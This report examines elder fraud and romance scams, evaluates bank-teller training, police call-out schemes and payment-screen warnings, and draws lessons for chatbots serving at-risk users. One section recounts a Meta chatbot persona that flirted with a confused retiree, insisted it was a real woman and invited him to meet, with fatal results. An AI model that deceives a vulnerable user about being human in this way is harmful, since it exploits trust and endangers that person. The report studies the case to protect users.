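# What elder-fraud and romance-scam interventions teach about protecting at-risk chatbot users

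## What are elder fraud and romance scams, and how do chatbots come into them?

Elder financial exploitation is the illegal or improper use of an older person's money or property, by a stranger or by someone the person knows. Examples include a caller who poses as a bank's security department, a nephew who takes money from a joint account for himself, and a carer who cashes the person's cheques improperly. In a romance scam, the offender builds a false intimate relationship, usually online, and then asks for money or proposes an investment. Banks, regulators, police forces and charities have tried for about two decades to stop victims from handing over money. Companies that run AI chatbots now deal with many of the same people, because users discuss their savings and love lives with chatbots, and some grow attached to the chatbot itself.

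A third term, authorised payment fraud, refers to fraud in which the offender deceives the victim into making the payment personally, so the bank receives a genuine instruction from its customer. Routh and Toh (2025), in *How Do Consumers' Fraud Experiences Vary with Their Financial Vulnerability?*, explain how this affects the victim's chance of a refund. When a thief moves money without the customer's consent, American rules often require the bank to refund it. For electronic transfers, federal Regulation E caps the customer's liability at $50 if the customer reports the theft within two days and at $500 if they report it within sixty. When the customer sent the money, as in most scams, the bank typically has no duty to refund it.

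The three terms overlap. A man of 35 who sends cryptocurrency to an invented girlfriend has suffered a romance scam and authorised payment fraud, but he is too young for elder exploitation. A son who drains his mother's account under a power of attorney commits elder exploitation, but she never sent a payment. *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), a study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes a composite case that fits all three terms. An older man asks a money-transfer company to send a large sum abroad. He tells the clerk that his fiancée, whom he met online and has yet to meet in person, needs the money to visit him. Everything he says is true as far as he knows. The company blocks the transfer because it finds the recipient in earlier suspicious-activity reports, information the customer could not have provided.

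### How much people lose

Most accounts quote figures from two American agencies, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which count only what victims report. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in reported losses to internet crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to *New FBI Report*, a summary by AARP, the American advocacy organisation for people over 50. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of those losses. According to Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, older people's losses rose by 59 per cent in a year and their complaints by 37 per cent, so the average loss per complaint also grew. The FTC, which collects reports on consumer fraud more broadly, recorded about $16 billion for 2025, its highest figure yet. The two datasets overlap, so their totals should not be added together.

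The FBI lists $929 million in losses under confidence and romance fraud, far less than the $8.6 billion it lists under investment fraud. Techlicious, a technology site quoting the FBI's report, attributes $584 million of the romance losses, nearly two thirds, to people over 60. The romance category probably leaves out some losses from romance scams. The FTC (2026) describes a typical romance scam as a long courtship that ends in an offer to help the victim invest, and a complaint about such a case could easily be counted as investment fraud.

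A small number of very large losses drives the trend among older people. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) cites the FTC's latest report to Congress, in which 6 per cent of older victims lost $100,000 or more and accounted for 70 per cent of the age group's total losses. The number of older people reporting a loss of that size rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to what a typical victim loses. For romance scams, the FTC reports a loss of $2,020 per person, while Dutch authorities registered 264 people who lost money to such scams in 2023, at an average of nearly €29,000.

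*New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports the FTC's estimate that older Americans lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025, depending on how the agency adjusts for unreported cases. Because so many losses may go unreported, a fall in reported losses after a bank introduces a safeguard is weak evidence by itself that the safeguard worked. Victims may have reported less. Only a comparison with similar people who did not get the safeguard can show whether it reduced losses.

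### Strangers and relatives

American banks and money-transfer companies must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury when they suspect a crime involving more than a certain amount of money. Since 2013, the electronic form has had a box for elder financial exploitation. Staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) read the narratives in a random sample of 1,051 such reports from April 2013 to September 2017 and coded who the suspect was. *Elder Financial Exploitation Suspicious Activity Reports* (Karp and Ortiz, 2019) presents the results. In its figures, a "fiduciary" is someone with legal authority to manage another person's money, such as an agent under a power of attorney.

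| Suspect | Share of reports | Of these, older person lost money | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 51% | 75% | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| Anyone the older person knew | 36% | 79% | $50,200 | $23,200 |
| Family member | 25% | 82% | $42,700 | $24,900 |
| Fiduciary | 7% | 88% | $83,600 | $33,800 |
| Carer outside the family | 4% | 76% | $57,800 | $21,800 |

The last three rows are overlapping subsets of the second. Some later papers have confused them. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, by Carlin, Umar and Yi, attributes 36 per cent of the cases to family members, but the Bureau's figure is 25 per cent. In about 14 per cent of reports the relationship was unclear.

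Strangers appear in the reports twice as often as relatives, but relatives take about two and a half times as much on average. The suspected family member was an adult child in 62 per cent of cases. Relatives may take more partly because the suspicious activity lasts longer, averaging 197 days when the suspect was a relative and 120 days across all reports. A relative doesn't need to win the victim's trust and can go on taking money for months.

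The 51 per cent figure should be treated with some caution because it depends on who filed the reports. Strangers were behind the scams described in 69 per cent of reports from money-transfer companies, but only 27 per cent of those from banks and credit unions, where two thirds of the suspects were people the customer knew. Money-transfer companies filed 15 per cent of all elder-exploitation reports in 2013 and 58 per cent in 2017, so a sample from 2013 alone would probably have made relatives look like the larger problem. The reports are also unproven suspicions, and the Bureau estimates that they capture less than 2 per cent of actual incidents. The ordering of the losses holds despite these doubts, for medians as well as averages. It matters because many safeguards rely on a relative to protect the older person from a stranger.

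### How a romance scam proceeds

In a webinar on the same reports, CFPB staff (2019) said romance scams were the most common type of scam they had found. Victims of romance scams also take the offender's side more stubbornly than victims of other scams. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) draws on 50 empirical studies to write a "crime script", a step-by-step account of how offenders commit a particular crime. Its nine scenes run from preparation to aftermath, and offenders skip scenes, repeat them and go back to earlier ones when a victim resists. The review catalogues tactics but did not measure loyalty, so explanations of why a victim defends the offender are inferences from those tactics.

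To start a romance scam, the offender invents a person, takes photographs from a stranger's account or generates them with AI, and writes a biography that often mentions religion, hobbies or the reason for seeking a partner. Some offenders pick out people who are widowed, divorced or visibly well off, while others message hundreds of people and see who answers. Many study the target's social media first and adjust the persona to fit. The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025* reports that 60 per cent of the romance scams reported to the FTC that year began on social media. A victim who meets someone with the same faith and the same bereavement has no particular reason to suspect that the similarities were planned. Real couples have such coincidences too, and the victim may later cite them as proof that the relationship is real.

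Grooming follows, usually after the offender has moved the conversation to a private channel such as WhatsApp, out of reach of the dating site's moderators. It can last months, and in extreme cases a scam has gone on for eight years. The offender messages the victim every day, declares love early and often, plans a shared future and may send gifts. The offender also asks the victim to keep the relationship from friends and family, saying that outsiders would judge it. When a daughter eventually says that the fiancé is a fraud, the victim sees the judgment he predicted, which makes him more credible.

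The first request for money tends to be small, such as a phone, a passport fee or part of an air fare. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan identify this as the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a minor favour makes a larger one easier to obtain. By now the victim has had weeks or months of affection, and helping a partner with a ticket seems ordinary. The victim sees paying as an act of love and refusing as mean, so anyone who later calls the payment stupid seems to be attacking the victim's generosity as well as the offender's honesty.

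After that the story escalates, from a ticket to a car accident to trouble with customs, often with a supposed doctor or lawyer confirming it. The offender nearly always promises repayment, so each new payment can look like the way to recover the earlier ones. If the victim hesitates, the offender goes back to courtship, falls silent for days, threatens to end the relationship, or threatens suicide. Offenders also coach victims in what to tell bank staff and family. By now, admitting that it is a fraud would mean losing both the money and the partner, and many victims later describe losing the relationship as worse. Some also have reason to keep quiet because they have forwarded money for the offender and may count as accomplices.

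The scam may continue even after the victim discovers it. Some offenders confess, claim to have fallen in love along the way, and ask for money again. Others come back posing as a lawyer or investigator who can recover the lost money for a fee, or sell the victim's details to other scammers on what the trade calls a "sucker list". Victims who tell friends or relatives often meet anger and reproach. The shame makes them less likely to go to the police, and the offender, or whoever scams them next, is then one of the few people still speaking to them kindly.

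### The dispute over who is at risk

Older people lose more money to fraud, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are easier to defraud. In the FBI's data for 2025, people over 60 lost $7.7 billion, while people in their thirties and forties lost $4.6 billion. But as Novak points out, baby boomers own about 51 per cent of American wealth and millennials about 11 per cent, and an offender who empties a victim's accounts will take more from someone with more savings. Ross, Grossmann and Schryer reviewed the research in 2014 and found no compelling evidence that consumer fraud affects older people more often than others. In the 2025 data, older people filed some 201,000 complaints, about one in five, which is no more than their share of the population. This is only weak support for the review's finding, because complaint counts depend on who chooses to report.

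The case for treating age as a risk rests mainly on health. Carlin and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 to 20 per cent of people over 65 have mild cognitive impairment and that about a third of those develop dementia within five years. In the CFPB's sample, suspicious activity lasted 158 days when the bank noted diminished capacity, compared with 120 days overall. An average for everyone over 60 hides this minority. Surveys may miss it too, because people who do not realise they were defrauded cannot report it.

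Circumstances other than age also matter. Routh and Toh used a Federal Reserve survey to compare people who could not cover a $400 emergency with people who had three months' expenses saved. In 2023, 11 per cent of the first group experienced fraud on an account or product other than a credit card, compared with 7 per cent of the second. In the first group, 4.6 per cent had losses they never recovered, compared with 1.6 per cent in the second. The survey cannot show cause and effect. Routh and Toh suggest that money worries may distract people from the signs of a scam, but fraud can also be why somebody has no savings.

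Psychologists have recently begun to treat vulnerability as a condition that comes and goes. In *The scammers' psychological warfare*, Hanoch, Wood and colleagues describe research on what makes some people more susceptible as only just emerging, and their examples of how widely fraud reaches include a journalist, a dentist and a retired engineer. In a commentary on that article, Jacob Stanley and David Smith of Temple University write that "Vulnerability unfolds over time" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*). They want researchers to study the moments when a person, a setting and a technology combine to make exploitation possible, instead of relying on static profiles of "at-risk" people. This is a proposal for research more than a finding, but it fits the evidence better than an age limit does. The age limits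 in use are administrative. The FTC (2025) counts people as older from 60 because a statute defines "elder" that way, and the Treasury set no minimum age for banks' reports, some of which concern people in their fifties.

An "at-risk user" of a chatbot is therefore best understood as someone of any age whose present circumstances make exploitation or serious harm more likely. A chatbot often has no reliable information about a user's age, but the user may well have mentioned relevant circumstances earlier in the conversation, such as the recent death of their wife.

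### Three positions a chatbot can occupy

An offender can use a chatbot to carry out a scam. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* says the FBI has seen offenders use AI to produce social media profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and fake videos of public figures or relatives. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, of which AARP attributes $352 million to older people. The count includes only complaints in which somebody noticed or suspected the use of AI, so it would miss a well-made forgery. Researchers have also tested whether language models can conduct the courtship in a romance scam. The victim in these cases never knowingly deals with a chatbot, so the remedy is to stop the offender from using one, and the experience of bank tellers is of little help.

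In other cases the user becomes attached to the chatbot itself. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, set off for New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created and offered on Facebook Messenger. He believed Billie was a young woman who was expecting him. He fell while hurrying for the train, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the events for Reuters from the family's account and the chat transcript.

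Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had lately been confused. He had got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. The whole conversation is about a thousand words long. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and according to his daughter every reply from the chatbot after that was flirtatious. He addressed the persona as a sister and told it about his stroke. When it said it had feelings for him beyond sisterly love, he suggested that they wait until they had met. The chatbot then proposed meeting that weekend. He asked repeatedly whether the woman was real, and the chatbot told him that she was and gave him a street address and a door code.

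No one asked him for money, so this was not a romance scam as defined above, and nothing in Horwitz's account suggests that anyone at Meta meant him harm. But the messages closely follow the grooming scene, with early declarations of love, a promised meeting and reassurance whenever he doubted. His wife thought a scammer was luring him into the city to rob him. The family tried several ways to stop him that day. His wife questioned him about the friend he was visiting, and his daughter argued with him by phone. His wife also took him on an errand and hid his phone. Finally, his son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking device.

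The chat did open with a notice that AI generates the messages, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the persona's name, next to a blue tick like the one Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. One death cannot show how common such harm is, but the chatbot's behaviour was not isolated. Meta's internal standards did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them, and four months later a Reuters reporter still received similar invitations. Where the company's own product generates the deception, the obvious first remedy is to change the product, before helping users to see through it.

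In the remaining position, the chatbot advises a user whom someone else is deceiving. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her word a loan application, and mentions that the money is for her fiancé, an engineer whose equipment is stuck in customs. The chatbot cannot look up the recipient's account, as the money-transfer company could in the CFPB's example, and its only information about the fiancé comes from someone who loves him. But she may tell it far more about the relationship than she would tell a bank clerk, and weeks before the first payment. It can also unintentionally make matters worse by polishing the loan application or translating the love letters. This position is roughly a bank teller's, so the studies of tellers, warnings and hotlines apply most directly here.

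An adviser of this kind has to identify which users are in danger, and it will sometimes raise an alarm about someone who is not, which is a false positive. The share of alarms that are correct is called the positive predictive value. It depends on the detector and on the base rate, which is the share of screened people or conversations in which the danger is present. When the danger is rare, the positive predictive value can be low even for an accurate detector.

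## Do trained bank staff stop fraud at the counter?

Most customers who ask for $15,000 in cash have an ordinary reason, so a teller who suspects fraud starts with weak evidence. Banks now train their staff largely to get better evidence before the money leaves the account. AARP describes in detail one such case at a Fifth Third Bank branch in Columbus, Ohio.

A visibly shaken woman in her sixties came into a bank branch and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. The teller offered a cashier's cheque or a wire transfer instead, but she refused both. The branch manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office and asked about the boat, but the woman could say little about it. After about 20 minutes, she explained that a caller posing as a county sheriff had told her there was a warrant for her arrest for missing jury duty. Others posing as a captain and a judge had joined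 the call, and they wanted her to pay a bond by feeding the cash into a cryptocurrency kiosk in a local shop.

Pitts asked why the police would want money in a kiosk. She put the woman in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police, so that other people would tell her the same thing. She also asked her to fetch her phone from the car. The caller, who claimed to be a sheriff, had been holding on the line for 40 minutes, which a real sheriff would be unlikely to do. Even then, Pitts said, the woman was only "99.9 percent sure" it was a scam. Officers at the police station removed her last doubts by confirming that there was no warrant. She couldn't remember what she had told the callers about herself, so the bank opened new accounts for her.

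Offering a cashier's cheque instead of cash hardly inconveniences a customer who is really buying a boat, since the seller will usually accept one, but the cheque can't be used at a cryptocurrency kiosk, which takes only notes. "Tell me about the boat" is a harder question to prepare for than "Is this payment genuine?". Moving to a private office takes the customer away from the queue and from any companion.

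The companion matters because tellers also look for exploitation by relatives. American Banker's *Banks get help from AARP to spot elder abuse* lists warning signs including a second person who speaks for the customer, someone who wants power of attorney, a request for large quantities of gift cards, and a sudden transfer from a long-held account into one with another name on it. All of these can be innocent. Families help older relatives with their banking, so a teller has to ask before concluding anything.

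### The BankSafe pilot

Pitts had learned this approach from BankSafe, a free online course that AARP developed with bank employees and launched across the United States in 2019. Learners watch filmed scenarios and choose what the teller should do. In one, a son comes in with his father and wants to use the father's house as collateral for a landscaping business. The course took an hour, according to AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds*, but the version Chase and other banks now use takes 30 minutes.

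Before the launch, AARP and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology ran a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees of 82 banks and credit unions, at about 500 branches in 11 states. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* reports that trained staff stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, while untrained staff stopped $54,384. AARP often quotes the ratio of those totals, about 16 to 1, but the trained group was larger. Trained staff saved $865 per employee and untrained staff saved $70, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Those averages imply roughly 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones.

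This is a very large effect for an hour's training. Its credibility depends on whether the two groups were alike to begin with, which the published accounts don't establish. AARP recruited the institutions, so all of them had volunteered. Button, Karagiannopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing fraud victimisation against older adults*, write that the employees were "allocated" to experimental and control groups, which may or may not mean at random. AARP and Virginia Tech mention a control group in their summaries but don't explain how they formed it. If managers chose who was trained, they may have picked their keenest tellers or those who serve the most older customers. The researchers did find the same advantage regardless of employees' earlier training, which rules out that training as an explanation.

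There are two other reasons for caution. If trained and untrained staff worked side by side, an untrained teller with a suspicious withdrawal might have called over a trained colleague, who then got the credit. That would widen the gap between the groups without saving customers any more money. AARP, which developed the training, also helped evaluate it. Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) names AARP's BankSafe director, Jilenne Gunther, as a co-author of the research report with the university's Pamela Teaster.

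A single case may also account for much of the difference. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer in the pilot avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist. Neither Next Avenue nor AARP says whether the trained group's $900,915 in savings includes that sum. If it does, the group saved $400,915 in its other cases, about $385 per employee, and the ratio falls from about 12 to about 5.5.

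The pilot's other results make this fairly plausible. Trained staff reported suspected exploitation at a little over four times the rate of untrained staff but saved 12 times as much money, or roughly three times as much per report. Training may make tellers better at stopping big cases, but one half-million-dollar save would produce the same pattern, and without it the ratios for reports and money nearly agree. It is probably safer to read the pilot as showing a four- to sixfold difference, which would still be impressive if the groups were comparable.

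The pilot is also much weaker evidence about romance scams, because it mostly concerns relatives. Next Avenue reports that a family member was the perpetrator in 70 per cent of the cases in which staff saved money, and most of the course deals with offenders whom the victim knows. The CFPB likewise found that customers knew two thirds of the suspects in banks' own reports. When a son answers every question for his father, a teller can ask to speak to the father alone, but a romance-scam victim often arrives alone and sincerely wants to pay. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), whose research committee included both Gunther and Teaster, warns researchers not to conflate scams by strangers with exploitation by people the victim knows.

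AARP now estimates that organisations with BankSafe training have saved $400 million. The estimate uses self-reported account data and the average losses prevented in the Virginia Tech study, so any weakness in that study also affects the estimate. If the average includes the half-million-dollar case, that one case raises the estimated savings for every bank trained since.

### The Banking Protocol

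The Banking Protocol, a British scheme launched in October 2016, has a longer record and adds a police response. Bank staff who notice something like an unusually large cash withdrawal take the customer aside and ask further questions. If the answers confirm the suspicion, staff call the local police, who send officers to the branch as a priority. Afterwards the customer may get fraud-prevention advice, a referral to social services or extra checks on future payments.

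The customers helped in 2018 were 71 years old on average, according to Action Fraud's *Bank branch response scheme prevents victims losing £38m to fraud in 2018*. The figures below come from that announcement, Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme* (2023) and the *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, the latest from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The averages for 2022, 2025 and the whole period are the totals divided by the number of calls.

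| Period | Calls to police | "Fraud prevented" | Average per call | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,240 | £38m | £8,960 | 231 |
| 2022 | 11,643 | £55.5m | about £4,770 | 197 |
| 2025 | 12,034 | £58.8m | about £4,890 | 136 |
| Since launch in 2016 | over 81,000 | £433m | about £5,300 | 1,662 |

Calls nearly tripled between 2018 and 2025, but the average sum per call nearly halved and arrests fell by about two fifths. Police made one arrest for every 18 calls in 2018 and one for every 88 in 2025. This may be partly because the scheme now covers more than branches. Surrey Police say call-centre and fraud-team staff can also alert police, who will sometimes visit the customer at home. In a remote scam, there is often nobody nearby to arrest. Staff may also have become more willing to call on slight suspicion, which would bring in smaller sums and more false alarms. UK Finance's totals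 don't count false alarms separately, so they can't show whether this happened.

The scheme works best when the offender is nearby. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A staff member called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both occupants. The police can do less about a romance scam. Surrey Police describe a victim who had fallen for someone posing as a US soldier posted to Ukraine. NatWest staff stopped a £1,500 payment, froze the account and brought in the police, but the supposed soldier was presumably out of reach.

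### What "fraud prevented" leaves out

The £58.8 million for 2025 is presumably the total that customers were about to hand over when staff called the police. Treating it as the effect of the scheme assumes that every payment would otherwise have reached a criminal and that no customer made the payment later in another way.

Neither assumption can hold every time. Some customers would have changed their minds on the way to meet the courier. Sceptical tellers would have stopped others anyway, because tellers stopped frauds before 2016 too, and BankSafe's untrained group stopped $54,384 without the course. A victim whose bank refuses to send £1,500 to a supposed soldier can also try another bank or borrow from a friend. British payment firms must now refund many victims of authorised payment fraud. UK Finance says that in the first year of these rules, victims got back 88 per cent of the losses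 covered. Stopping a covered payment at the counter therefore mainly protects the bank's money, although it also spares the customer distress.

The official total can also undercount the losses that tellers prevent. Nothing suggests that the roofers would have stopped at £31,000, and romance scammers typically follow one successful request with a larger one. A teller who ends a fraud early may therefore prevent much more than the sum on the withdrawal slip. The official total may well be too high, but nobody knows by how much, and it could be too low.

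Despite its faults, the BankSafe pilot provides better evidence than the British totals because it included an untrained group. A bank could get still better evidence by introducing the training to its branches in random order and comparing how much each branch's customers lost to fraud, through every channel, over the next year. The Protocol reached Britain's police forces in stages between October 2016 and March 2018, which would have allowed a rough version of this comparison.

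National losses are weak evidence of whether the Protocol works. UK Finance reports that losses to impersonation scams, which the Protocol often targets, fell to a record low in 2025, while losses to romance scams reached a record high. But in those years banks also changed their refund rules and payment screens, among other things, and offenders changed their methods, so it is hard to attribute either trend to the Protocol.

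Companies have little reason to be cautious when they count the losses they prevent. In the FTC's *Principles for Effective Training to Help Employees Spot, Stop, and Report Scams*, an advisory group of officials, businesses and consumer organisations recommends that companies calculate the dollar value of these losses and celebrate employees who intervene. This is sensible for morale, but staff who win awards for stopping fraud will tend to count doubtful cases as successes. JPMorganChase (2025) says it protected customers from losing $12 billion to fraud and scam attempts in one year. This figure has the same problem as the Protocol's, on a far larger scale.

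### Scam coaching

A teller's questions help only if the answers reveal signs of fraud, so offenders tell victims what to say, either beforehand or while they are talking to the bank. This is known as scam coaching, and the boat in Columbus was probably a cover story of this kind.

In August 2026, the Australian bank ANZ warned that scammers were increasingly coaching victims on what to say to their bank. According to ANZ's *Would I lie to you?* (2026), scammers who sell fake cryptocurrency investments tell victims to say that nobody is helping them and that they have done their own research. The scammers also tell victims that the bank asks questions because it doesn't want customers to make money with crypto. A victim who believes this will take each further question as confirmation. Some customers come into branches wearing headphones, or with a phone in a pocket, and receive instructions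 while they talk to staff.

In *A scammer coached his victim through a call with me*, Cheryl Wang, who works on the anti-scam team at the Singaporean bank DBS, recalls a phone call with a man in his seventies. He had tried to move $150,000 to a new account, something he had not done in decades with the bank. She blocked all withdrawals and questioned him for about 30 minutes. He answered calmly and even gave the correct address for the person he was paying.

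The customer would have passed any checklist, but he answered so smoothly that Wang was uneasy, since customers who get an unexpected call from the bank are usually tense. When he said he needed the money urgently for a credit card bill, she decided that he was a victim, because in her view no payment is ever that urgent. She told him to let her know if he was under duress. He hesitated, and a stranger on his phone demanded to know what was taking so long. It was a technical support scam. Wang refused to release the account and urged him to go to the police, which he did.

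Wang's suspicion was right, but calmness is generally a poor warning sign because most calm customers with good answers are telling the truth. ANZ and DBS also had good reason to publicise the cases they caught. Neither bank's account includes customers whom scammers had coached well enough to get past staff, and neither bank says how many there were.

Shop warnings seem to face a similar difficulty. In interviews cited by the FTC's review, people who had paid scammers in gift cards said they had seen the warnings posted in the shops, but the scammers had coached them to ignore them. The review also cites evidence that having another person to talk to can help. The FTC's committee suggests this may be because it breaks the emotional state that the scammer has created. The teller can be that person if the customer doesn't already see the bank as the enemy.

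JPMorgan Chase addresses this problem partly through a Scam Interruption team, which contacts customers while a scam is under way. The bank says it developed the team with behavioural psychologists and investigators. It also hired a behavioural scientist, Elizabeth Huppert, to work with call-centre and branch staff. She studied customers' calls with scammers and found that the scammers often condition people to distrust their banks. PYMNTS's *Bank Tellers Play Detective in Face of Rising Fraud*, which summarises a June 2026 *New York Times* report, quotes her as saying, "I'm trying to lower the trust in the scammer". She also wants to raise customers' trust in the bank enough that they have some doubt about doing what the scammer asks.

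This goal is modest but probably realistic. Someone who has spent months with a fiancé online will not drop him after one call from a fraud department, but a little doubt may be enough to delay a payment by a day. Pitts seems to have worked similarly. She gave the woman a reason to doubt the callers by asking about the kiosk, and was patient enough that the woman could believe the bank. In the training video Pitts remembered, when a customer denies the fraud, the banker lets them talk about it without necessarily agreeing.

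JPMorganChase's announcement contains no results for the team, so we don't know whether the approach works better than an ordinary fraud call. A few signs suggest that customers accept this sort of attention. In a survey by AARP (2024), 92 per cent of people aged 50 and over wanted their bank's staff to be trained to recognise and stop exploitation, up from 85 per cent in 2014. But customers who want trained staff may still find it hard to be taken aside themselves, and some come away ashamed. AARP also reports that fewer than half of consumers (41 per cent) trusted their institution more because of how it had handled a case of exploitation.

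### What practitioners believe

People who work in fraud prevention rate trained bank staff very highly. *Practitioner perspectives on what works in preventing fraud against older adults* (Button, Karagiannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experts and 334 survey responses about how effective various methods are. The best-rated groups of methods were technologies that block scam messages and calls, interventions by trained bank and care professionals, highly specific education, and coordinated partnerships. In *What Really Works in Preventing Fraud Against Older Adults?*, an article for GASA, an anti-scam industry alliance, Mark Button writes that intervention by trained bank staff came out as the most effective method. Respondents had a low opinion of general campaigns telling people to beware of scams.

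The survey collected opinions and did not measure losses. Practitioners have seen a lot of fraud, and their low opinion of general campaigns suggests that they don't approve of everything their field does. But they remember customers who were relieved to be stopped at the branch, and may never hear about those who went home and paid by phone. Some respondents also worked in the financial sector, so they were partly judging their own colleagues.

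Button acknowledges that rigorous trials are lacking. In their earlier review, Button and colleagues cite a literature search that found only 19 projects on fraud prevention of any kind. Yet they also call the training of bank staff "a proven strategy", citing only the BankSafe pilot, when "promising" would be fairer. The pilot results and practitioners' views both suggest that training helps, which is a reason to run a proper trial before treating the question as settled.

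### Which part does the work

BankSafe and the Banking Protocol each combine several measures, and the published results cover only their combined effect, so any view about which measure matters most has to rest on individual cases. In those cases, the live conversation clearly helped a good deal. Pitts and Wang each talked to a customer for 20 minutes or more and changed course when something unplanned came up (a phone left in a car, a sudden plea about a credit card bill). A fixed list of questions would have missed both, and a scammer could have learned the list.

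Both women also knew something about the customer that a stranger would not. Pitts recognised that her customer had not made a withdrawal like this before, and Wang could see that hers had banked for decades without making a transfer like this one. To pass such knowledge on, staff in the BankSafe pilot wrote their suspicions in the account notes, where tellers at other branches would see them. British police can also notify a bank when they find that one of its customers is vulnerable, and Surrey Police say that in many cases the bank had no idea. Banks received only 741 of these notifications in 2025, compared with more than 12,000 calls under the Protocol.

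Control over the money probably matters most when the scammer has coached the customer well. Wang's customer had an answer to everything, and if she had needed to persuade him before stopping the transfer, the $150,000 would have been lost. Where the law allows a bank to refuse or delay a payment, its staff can protect a customer who is still unconvinced after half an hour. Wang's block also kept her customer on the line, since he had no other way to get his account released. According to AARP, Pitts never had to refuse the withdrawal outright, but the woman needed cash that only the bank could give her, so she stayed in the office long enough to talk.

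## Do warnings and pauses on the payment screen work?

A customer who pays through a banking app never meets a teller, so the bank's last chance to interrupt a fraud is the payment screen. Banks add friction there, meaning any step that slows a decision, such as a warning, a question or a second confirmation. Friction costs very little per payment and reaches every customer. But unlike a teller, a screen can't detect that a customer is frightened or ask follow-up questions about what the payment is for.

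Payment screens are easier to test than bank tellers, because researchers can randomly assign people to see different versions and count who pays. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports an online experiment of this kind that 8,958 British adults completed. The Open Banking Implementation Entity commissioned the experiment. Britain's competition regulator set up the entity, and the country's nine largest current-account providers fund it.

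### Eight versions of a banking app

Each participant handled three payments in a mock app: an invoice for remodelling a kitchen, a laptop from a seller on Facebook Marketplace, and an overdue tax bill. One, picked at random, was fraudulent and had warning signs, such as awkward wording or a sender's address that didn't match the message. The other two were genuine. Participants earned half the value of each genuine payment they made and lost the full value of the fraudulent one if they paid it. Cancelling the fraudulent payment cost nothing, but cancelling a genuine one cost a sum stated in the task, so nobody could make money by refusing everything. The researchers paid participants £1 for every £1,000 earned in the game.

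The control group saw an app like those already on the market, with the usual warnings. The researchers added three elements to this app, separately and in combination: text warnings, exit options and screening. The text warnings drew on customers' dislike of losing money and on what other people do. The exit options were prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. With screening, the app asked extra questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly when it rated the payment as high-risk. About 1,100 people used each of the eight versions.

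| Version of the app | Fraudulent payments made | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 22% | 57% |
| Text warnings | 18% | 51% |
| Exit options | 10% | 43% |
| Text warnings and exit options | 8% | 37% |
| Screening | 23% | 65% |
| Screening and text warnings | 22% | 67% |
| Screening and exit options | 4% | 50% |
| All three | 6% | 49% |

Exit options reduced fraud the most. On their own, they cut fraudulent payments by more than half, while text warnings cut them by 18 per cent. When exit options were combined with screening, only 4 per cent of participants paid the fraudster, a fall of about four fifths. Screening without exit options did not reduce fraud, even though it showed customers a warning at the right moment. Akesson and colleagues infer that telling people about risk may not be enough, and that they also need a reminder that they can stop and a convenient way to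 do it.

The control app also let people cancel, and 83 per cent of its users agreed that cancelling was easy. The new buttons therefore probably worked by making an existing option easier to notice. A person who feels uneasy about a payment but sees only "Continue" has to think of cancelling on their own, possibly while somebody on the phone is hurrying them.

The effect of text warnings also varied with the type of fraud. They cut laptop fraud by 8 percentage points but had no measurable effect on the false tax bill. The researchers suggest that people who fear trouble with the tax office worry less about losing the money. The warnings may have backfired when combined with screening, as 41 per cent of participants then paid for the fraudulent laptop, compared with 33 per cent in the control group. There were 21 such comparisons in the experiment, so this result could easily be due to chance.

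### Better judgement or more caution

Every version that reduced fraud also reduced genuine payments. There are two ways to make fewer fraudulent payments. A customer can get better at telling fraud from honest business, or can simply refuse more of everything. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which uses a pair of rates. Here the hit rate, H, is the share of fraudulent payments that people refuse, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine payments that they refuse. Discrimination is then

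d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations (z of 50 per cent is 0, and z of 84 per cent is about 1). Someone who refuses payments at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero however many they refuse. A second measure, the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], captures caution. The lower it is, the more readily the person refuses.

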